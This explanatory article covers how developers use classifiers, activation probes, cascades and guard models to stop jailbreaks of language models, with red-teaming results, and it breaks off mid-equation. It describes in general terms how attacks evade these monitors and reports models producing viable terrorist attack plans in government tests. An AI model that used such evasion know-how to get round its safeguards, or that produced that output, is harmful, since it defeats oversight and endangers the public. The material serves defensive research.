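# Using AI to defend language models against jailbreaks, and who is responsible when the defences fail

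## What is a jailbreak, and why use AI to stop one?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt, which is whatever a user types or uploads. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, try to prevent them from giving some kinds of help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or code for a cyberattack. The measures they use to do this, whether inside the model or around it, are called safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

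Developers now use other AI systems to catch jailbreaks. The main tool is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores a message or an exchange as harmful or harmless. Classifiers help a great deal, but Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an account of its own safeguards, that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Protection also varies widely between products. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

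### Jailbreaks, plain failures and prompt injection

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, describes jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts by users to bypass safety guardrails, so intent is part of the definition. Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak, as when a model gives harmful output to someone who asked for it plainly or never wanted it.

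MLCommons grades a model's answers to hazardous prompts under normal conditions, applies attack techniques, grades the answers again by the same rubric, and reports the difference as the "Resilience Gap". The gap needs to be read alongside the two scores. If one model answers safely 60% of the time normally and 55% under attack, and another 99% and 80%, the first has the smaller gap but is less safe in both conditions.

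A harmful answer does the same harm whether or not the user had to trick the model to get it. In covert tests, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, used common AI platforms to draw up viable attack plans (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) identifies the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This result shows that safeguards failed, but the right repair depends on whether the testers had to trick the model. If they didn't, the developer needs to fix the model's ordinary refusals before working on defences against jailbreaks.

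Prompt injection is a different problem, though people often confuse the terms, as Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* points out. In prompt injection, the attacker plants hostile text in material that the model reads. For example, an assistant that summarises email may open a message in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward the inbox. According to Real Python's glossary entry *jailbreak*, a jailbreak targets the model's own restrictions on output, while prompt injection exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt. The attacker may want to steal data or use a tool without authorisation, as the security company Rapid7 notes, with no prohibited content involved. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, so a defence that watches users for bad intent would be watching the wrong person.

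### Why models can be jailbroken at all

Refusal is a learned behaviour. A developer shows the model many harmful requests, each paired with the desired response, and training adjusts the model until it tends to decline similar requests. This doesn't give the model a rule to check each time, so the developer relies on the tendency carrying over from the training examples to new prompts.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10 to the power of 80 possible strings of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but real prompts can run to thousands of words in any language, so training can cover only a tiny share of the meaningful ones. An attacker needs only one phrasing that the model fails to refuse, and can keep looking for it. The developer can't train the model to decline everything near a dangerous subject, because most people who ask about viruses or software flaws have good reasons. In a primer on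 malicious uses of generative AI, GAO attributes misuse to this difficulty of telling harmless requests from malicious ones, and notes that the US standards institute NIST found that no AI system can be fully secured.

The usual measure of resistance to jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts held out of the training data. With refusal training alone, the model refused only 14% of them, an attack success rate of 86%. Adding classifiers lowered the rate to 4.4%. These figures are nearly two years old and cover one set of attacks on one model, but they explain why developers stopped relying on refusal training alone.

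Current figures on jailbreaks come largely from red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to find weaknesses. The testing company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests and publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its contests, 1,179 of 4,508 participants achieved at least one break, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. On Gray Swan's separate benchmarks for weapons misuse, the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, failed in 1.4% of attempts involving chemical weapons and 2.9% of those involving biological weapons.

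These are chances per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a system that resists a technique once will probably resist a near copy of it, and the developer may close the account. The calculation is therefore only a reason not to treat a low rate as a low risk. The rate for the same attacks also depends on what the grader counts as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

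### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, when the US government responded to a reported jailbreak with export controls. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company wrote afterwards, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to produce something that is very unlikely to do harm and that the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all prohibited requests in a field, such as biological weapons.

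Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how many queries it must work on. Sharma and colleagues require it to work reliably on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and to yield highly detailed, specific information. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, restate the definition but require only a majority. A technique that unlocked five of eight test questions would meet the looser definition but probably not the stricter one, so a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is worth checking against the definition it uses.

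The case for worrying most about universal jailbreaks assumes an attacker who lacks expertise but wants to carry out a process that normally demands it. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person needs detailed help with nearly every step, and that the help must be reliable because a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Long processes favour the defender because the attacker has to get every step right. If a project has ten steps and a jailbreak technique yields a correct answer to each with an independent probability of 50%, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand. At 95% per step, it is about 60%. A universal jailbreak moves the attacker's chance of success from the first figure towards the second.

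This reasoning also applies to cyberattacks that take several steps. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that includes breadth as one of four axes. The others are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easy the technique is to obtain. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that covers similar ground, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

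Breadth is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a narrow jailbreak's score if a single output is grave enough, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. In biology, a narrow jailbreak could give a trained team the one piece of knowledge it lacks, and the argument about novices has little bearing on such a team. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

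### Why the checker has to be an AI

The simplest safeguard is a list of forbidden words, but it fails because a word's meaning depends on context. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of mustard and mustard gas. A longer list would distinguish mustard from mustard gas, but it would not resolve the harder cases in Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked "toxin" and "venom" would stop the pharmacologist, while a poisoner could get past it by avoiding both words.

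Judging whether a reply is harmful can require reading the question it answers. "Leave it overnight and strain it in the morning" is fine advice about cold coffee, but it could also be a step in making something harmful. In cybersecurity, even the whole exchange may not be enough, because breaking into a computer is a crime or a paid service depending on who authorised it, and neither a person nor a machine can be sure of that from the text alone.

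Human reviewers understand context, but they are too slow. A chatbot's reply streams to the user's screen as the model generates it, so a reviewer would have to approve each phrase before it appeared. There are also far too many messages. Gray Swan counts 5.7 million from its 4,508 contest participants. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 15,800 hours, and a popular chatbot has many thousands of times as many users. People can examine a small selection of cases afterwards, but for the live check a developer needs something that can interpret meaning in fractions of a second and costs little per message, which at present means another AI model.

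The checker is also a learned system, so it may have the same kind of weaknesses as the model it protects. Anthropic concedes that users can sometimes trick its classifiers. But a second system makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a prompt that gets past both the model's refusals and the classifier and still produces a useful answer. Mrinank Sharma, who leads Anthropic's safeguards research, told *MIT Technology Review* that the aim is to make jailbreaking take enough effort to deter a lot of people.

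### Where a defence can act

Some safeguards apply before a user sends a request. Those described in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 overview of current practice, include filtering dangerous material out of training data, testing models before release, and access control, which limits who may use a model or some of its abilities. The rest apply once a request arrives. For example, a student might ask a chatbot how snake venom led to a blood-pressure drug.

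A classifier can check a request as early as the prompt. It scores the student's question before the model answers, and the system blocks the request if the score is high enough. For Fable 5, Anthropic sends a blocked request to a less capable model, so the user still gets some answer.

If the question passes, the model's training influences whether it answers or declines. To choose each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes large sets of numbers called activations. A classifier called a linear probe can check these activations for signs of harmful content. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

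A classifier can also score the reply as it streams, and the system cuts the reply off if the score goes too high. Cunningham and colleagues check the reply in batches of tokens, together with the prompt, because text that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. The defence also depends on the code that acts on the classifier's score. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

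Finally, a defender can check the account's history. Our student's question means little alone, but a hundred questions over a month, each closer to toxin production, form a pattern that no check on a single exchange would reveal. This analysis comes too late to stop the reply, but it can lead to a ban or a better classifier. It also requires storing the conversations, which many business customers do not want. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system that would store such data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control.

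### Missed attacks and false positives

Each of these checks can miss an attack or block a harmless request, which is called a false positive. A classifier produces a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse.

Because attacks are rare, a classifier with even a small error rate on harmless traffic can block far more harmless requests than attacks. If 100 of a million exchanges are attacks, a classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else will stop 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99 attacks, and false positives rise to 1%, it will block about 9,000 more harmless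 requests to stop four more attacks, which may or may not be worthwhile depending on what those attackers were trying to obtain.

Developers make this choice deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in one of their experiments so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead accepted more false positives than in any earlier launch. It widened what it calls the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier is set to block. The margin also stops some jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

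## How do classifiers detect and block a jailbreak?

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how to build an accurate classifier. Sharma and colleagues described the company's Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that needs far less computation, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. The 2025 version is now mostly of historical interest, but the successor uses the same training method.

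### Turning written rules into a classifier

Training begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sort content into permitted and prohibited categories. A constitution about chemical weapons might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibit help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on prohibited content could learn to flag anything about chemistry. Expanding the permitted list was one of the main changes Sharma and colleagues made to reduce false positives.

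A constitution is too short to train a classifier on directly, so a language model turns it into examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model without refusal training to write prompts in every category, then harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A translated prompt keeps its original label, harmful or harmless, which pushes the classifier to rely on content rather than wording. Contractors supplied more harmless text.

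This procedure lets a developer respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks to accumulate. But model-generated prompts may differ from the ones people send. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

The classifiers are language models too. For the improved 2025 system, the team fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on the labelled examples to make two classifiers. The input classifier scored the prompt, and the output classifier scored the reply. Because the reply streams to the user, the output classifier had to estimate after every token whether the complete reply would be harmful. Larger classifiers, more training examples and a wider range of rewritings generally raised the share of attacks caught at a given false-positive rate.

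A trained classifier only produces a score, so the last step is to choose thresholds. The team tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Under one limit, the protected model could refuse at most 0.5% more of WildChat's multi-turn conversations than the unprotected model did. Another developer could use the same classifiers with stricter or looser limits.

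### How the 2025 version performed

Two of the best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers, thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak and a tiny rise in refusals, come from different systems. The red-teamers attacked an early prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants tried to make it answer ten prohibited questions in detail, for a prize of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues report over 3,000 hours of effort, the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720. Nobody submitted a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a usable product.

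The improved system refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model alone, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. The paper's evidence that this usable version resisted attack came from automated tests, in which the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

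Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week in February 2025. The company reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days. Then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Attacking was easier than it would normally be because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and an automated grader gave participants immediate feedback, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to act on an answer to find out whether it was right.

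Attack success rates from different sets of prompts are hard to compare. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming, the rate was 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Participants had altered their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that even a model without any safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, so the 14% doesn't mean that refusal training worked better here than in the automated tests, where the rate was 86%.

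### Scoring the prompt and the reply together

Separate classifiers for prompts and replies can miss a harmful exchange when the prompt and the reply each look acceptable on their own. When Anthropic tested its classifiers further, red-teamers found attacks that got past them this way.

The attacks also tended to make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Because the drop varied so much between attacks, Cunningham and colleagues thought attackers could probably develop new ones that harmed the answers less.

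Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the prompt and reply together as each batch of the reply's tokens arrives. This makes replies harder to disguise, because a disguised reply is useful to the attacker only if someone who knows the prompt can make sense of it, and the classifier now has the prompt too. The existing input classifier worked well in the new role, so the team didn't need a new training method. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair, because a Haiku-sized model now processed the replies instead of a smaller one.

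To compare its designs, Anthropic offered red-teamers bounties of up to $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities they found. It defined these as attacks that obtain answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

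### The cascade and what it costs

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running an accurate classifier that needs a lot of computation on all of it is wasteful. A cascade runs a lighter first stage on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more demanding second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only adds some computation. A cascade can work well even if it escalates 10% of all requests for a closer check, whereas refusing that many would make the system useless.

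The average compute per exchange is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of traffic escalated. In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If a full check by the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that because it runs on every exchange.

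The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from building the second stage from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and making the software around it more efficient. The updated second stage would have cut computation threefold by itself. Multiplying that by the cascade's saving, 1 ÷ 0.43 or about 2.3, gives a predicted reduction of nearly sevenfold. This estimate is somewhat too high, perhaps because the inputs are rounded and running two classifiers adds some computation of its own.

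A cascade has a weakness that a single classifier lacks, because the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses. If the first stage missed 10% of attacks, the whole system could catch at most 90%. The team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade. None of the five got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's own evidence therefore shows that a bounty can fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists.

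### Linear probes

Since the first stage accounted for most of the cost, a cheaper first stage offered the largest saving. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which uses activations that the protected model has already computed. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers join the lists from all the layers into one long list, a(t), for the token at position t. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

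z(t) = W · a(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

W is the list of weights, and z(t) is a raw score called a logit. The second formula converts the logit into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 3 means about 95%, and a logit of −3 means about 5%.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. In the paper's example, which uses Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

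A probe that acted on every token's score separately would raise too many false alarms. A harmless reply may contain a thousand tokens, and one freak score among them would be enough to stop it. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose one token scores 10 and the 15 before it score −4. The high score alone would give a probability above 99.99%, but the average is (10 − 60) / 16, or about −3.1, which gives a probability of about 4%, so the reply continues. If the next tokens also score 10, the average becomes positive after four of them. A window of 16 tokens worked about best in the team's tests, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only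 one number between tokens.

### Training a probe on text that is not harmful yet

A subtler problem is that each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, that paragraph appears once under the label "harmful" and once under "harmless". When training gives every token equal weight, the best the probe can do is predict a 50% chance of harm for this harmless paragraph.

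Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. Training adjusts the probe to minimise a quantity called the loss, here written L:

L = Σ w(t) · ℓ(t)

w(t) = e^(s(t)/τ) / Σ e^(s(u)/τ)

The term ℓ(t) is the penalty at position t for disagreeing with the label. It is −ln p if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the probability that corresponds to s(t). A softmax turns the scores into weights w(t), which add up to 1 because the denominator sums over all positions u. The setting τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the team used τ = 1.

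Suppose a harmful exchange has three positions, and the probe gives them smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 because the first two belong to the innocent opening. The penalties are about 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.7, and training would push the probe to raise its scores for the opening. With softmax weights, the third position receives 99.8% of the weight and the loss is only about 0.06, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless.

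Giving low scores to everything would not keep the loss small, because at least one position in the harmful exchange has to score high. If all three of its positions scored −4, they would share the weight equally and the loss would be about 4.

The same weights also increase the loss for false alarms. If the exchange with scores of −4, −4 and 3 is harmless, the loss is about 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. This matches how the probe works in practice, since one confident false alarm can interrupt a reply even if every other score was right.

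The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts they had never used for training. The probe let through the most attacks when trained without smoothing or softmax weights, and the fewest when trained with both. Using every layer also helped. With all three classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, lower than the cascade's old first stage and almost as low as its Haiku 4.5 second stage. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which an average over everyday conversations can hide.

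### Combining the probe and the classifier

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold to a full check. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Because the probe adds almost no computation, the system uses on average about 5.5% of the computation of a full check per exchange. The earlier cascade used 43%, roughly eight times as much.

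For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of harm of about 44%. With an illustrative threshold of 0, the exchange would pass. If the classifier had given −2, the final score would be 0.20 and the system would block the exchange, even though the classifier's score alone corresponds to a probability of only 12%. The classifier can therefore outweigh a positive probe score, but only if its own score is negative enough.

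Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, the probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than those of another separate classifier did, and the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone. The team chose the weights for the combination using the same data it used to measure the result, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. The effect was probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well.

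Anthropic also argues for probes on the grounds that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than the activations behind it. This is plausible, since the model has to process the meaning of a request to answer it usefully. But attackers have had less practice against probes than against older defences, and Google's tests are less encouraging.

### How the four systems compare

The table gives Anthropic's own results. It shows computation relative to the older pair of classifiers and includes only high-risk vulnerabilities. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate, assuming that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate.

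| System | Computation | Traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
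| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. The final system uses about 3.5% as much computation as the older pair and less than one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 system added 23.7% for the model it protected. With an increase this small, a developer has little financial reason to leave such a safeguard out.

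The evidence on robustness is much weaker. The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery, made after 30 hours of work in a campaign that totalled an estimated 1,736 hours. A second discovery would have doubled the rate. Its confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand queries and overlaps most of the interval for the oldest system. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, but if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

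Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat firmer evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the two older systems had 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in the same direction about 4% or 5% of the time. All three newer systems score the prompt and reply together, so the data give some support to that change, but the data don't show which of the three is the most robust.

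Even in this comparison, the tests weren't quite equally hard. Between campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on every question. The practice material should have helped the attackers, while the new rewards may have discouraged them from submitting partial successes. The systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers argue that this matters little because the classifier largely determines the whole system's robustness.

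The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports depends on the baseline. It compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but in the newer paper's own comparison the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was closer to a third. The final system also refused more requests than the cascade before it, about 0.05% compared with 0.036%. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a flag rate, which includes any attacks the system correctly blocked.

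### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google used a similar design for a different problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from a single middle layer and score only the prompt, so their error rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

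Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several codebases, but training probes on such prompts is expensive. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. After training on short prompts, it missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. A harmful request of 50 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code makes up less than 0.006% of the average, so it barely changes the score.

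Relying on the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but causes false alarms, because a few tokens in a harmless prompt of a million will score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The researchers selected a design that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Like Anthropic's 16-token smoothing, it ignores a single stray token but can still detect a short harmful passage. Training on long prompts also worked, but the training cost 22 times as much.

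The researchers designed some of the probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best performance the researchers thought possible.

Google's cascade has two thresholds, while Anthropic's first stage has one. A prompt passes if the probe's score is very low, and the system treats it as an attack without further checks if the score is very high. Only prompts in between go to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone. At another setting, it still did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that it sent only about 2% of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error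 bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

"Fewer errors" refers to a weighted score. The researchers counted a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack because real attacks are very rare. A developer more worried about attacks would choose different weights and might prefer a different probe. Anthropic makes the same kind of judgement when it fixes a refusal rate, then looks for the classifier that catches the most attacks at that rate.

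In tests on attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, missed 8.7%. On attacks that another AI model had rewritten to be harder to detect, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Reading activations therefore doesn't reliably protect against attacks that differ from the training data. The researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google nevertheless uses probes informed by this work in Gemini, where they add a check on every prompt at very little cost.

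### Classifiers in use in late 2026

Anthropic has since extended the design from weapons to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model's output and the probe's score then together determine whether to block the conversation. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which detected harm, this one detects a topic. They note that OpenAI's two-stage systems of 2025 also checked the topic first. A topic check should be harder to evade than a judgement about harm, but it sends more harmless traffic to the second stage, which takes more compute.

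Anthropic also changed the training data. It began with real examples of prohibited cyber exchanges, added variations resembling the jailbreaks that most concerned it, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse. In an internal test, an attacking model had up to 400 calls to achieve a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a simulated environment. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

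Since June 2026 the company has also used the protected model itself as a detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude returns a few tokens that state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The assessments should also improve as the models do.

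On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for automatic blocking, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused, but it is more tolerable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other checks had missed. Because the 78% and 94% measure agreement with the stronger classifier, an attack that both missed would not lower either figure.

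## What else can AI do against jailbreaks besides classifying messages?

Developers can also use language models' general ability to interpret text and follow rules. A second model can judge whether a request is acceptable, and the protected model can learn to reason about the rules before it answers. An attacking model can look for jailbreaks before the public finds them, and AI can help repair the safeguards after someone finds one. Large developers combine these methods with classifiers like those described above.

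### A second model as judge

A guard model is a language model that checks the messages going to or from another model. Anthropic's classifiers are guard models too, but many others are general products that a company can download and put in front of any chatbot. The best known are Meta's Llama Guard models. For the first, in 2023, Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and it built later versions on newer Llama models. Researchers still compare new monitors with Llama Guard 4, from 2025, as *OwlSight* (2026) does.

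In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the first three versions on prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak. On average, the first missed 66% of the attacks, the second 41% and the third 26%.

A guard that has to finish before the model can start makes every user wait. SelfDefend, a system by Wang and colleagues, avoids most of this delay by sending each prompt to two models at once. The protected model begins its answer while a "shadow" model only checks for harmful content. The system holds the answer back until the shadow model returns "No", meaning that it found nothing. If it returns a harmful passage instead, the user gets a refusal that quotes the passage.

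SelfDefend added an average of 0.03 to 0.08 seconds of delay across harmless prompts and attacks, depending on the version. Running a Llama Guard model first added 0.26 to 0.51 seconds. Much of SelfDefend's advantage comes from its parallel design, which also works with other guard models.

The researchers wrote two alternative instructions for the shadow model. Under the direct instruction, it identifies which part of the prompt breaks the safety rules. Under the intent instruction, it summarises in one sentence what the user really wants, then judges that summary. With GPT-4 as both the shadow model and the model being defended, the direct instruction cut the average attack success rate from about 32% to 5%. To save money, the team trained a small Llama 2 model to imitate GPT-4's verdicts on about 39,000 prompts, and it protected the models about as well.

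These results come from models now several generations old, and attackers who adapt to the defence do better. When the small model with the direct instruction protected GPT-3.5, three automated attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average if they targeted GPT-3.5 alone, and about 20% of the time if they targeted the whole system. SelfDefend also checks only the prompt, so it cannot catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looks innocent.

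False positives were a problem with the direct instruction, which led the small model to reduce the share of ordinary prompts that GPT-4 answered by 2.6 percentage points, from 97.3% to 94.7%. With the intent instruction, the share fell by only 0.3 points. The 2.6-point drop is about 50 times the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused, although the two tests used different prompts.

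### When the judge shares the model's blind spots

A judge helps only if it catches attacks that the protected model would have answered. In SelfDefend's tests, GPT-3.5 served as both the judge and the protected model. With the direct instruction, the judge missed 88% of attacks on average, and adding it lowered the attack success rate only from about 65% to 60%. With the intent instruction, the same judge lowered the rate to 24%, so a developer can get a much better judge by changing only the instruction.

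A judge can be accurate overall and still fail on the attacks that matter. The chance that an attack gets past both models is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(judge misses, given that the model fails)

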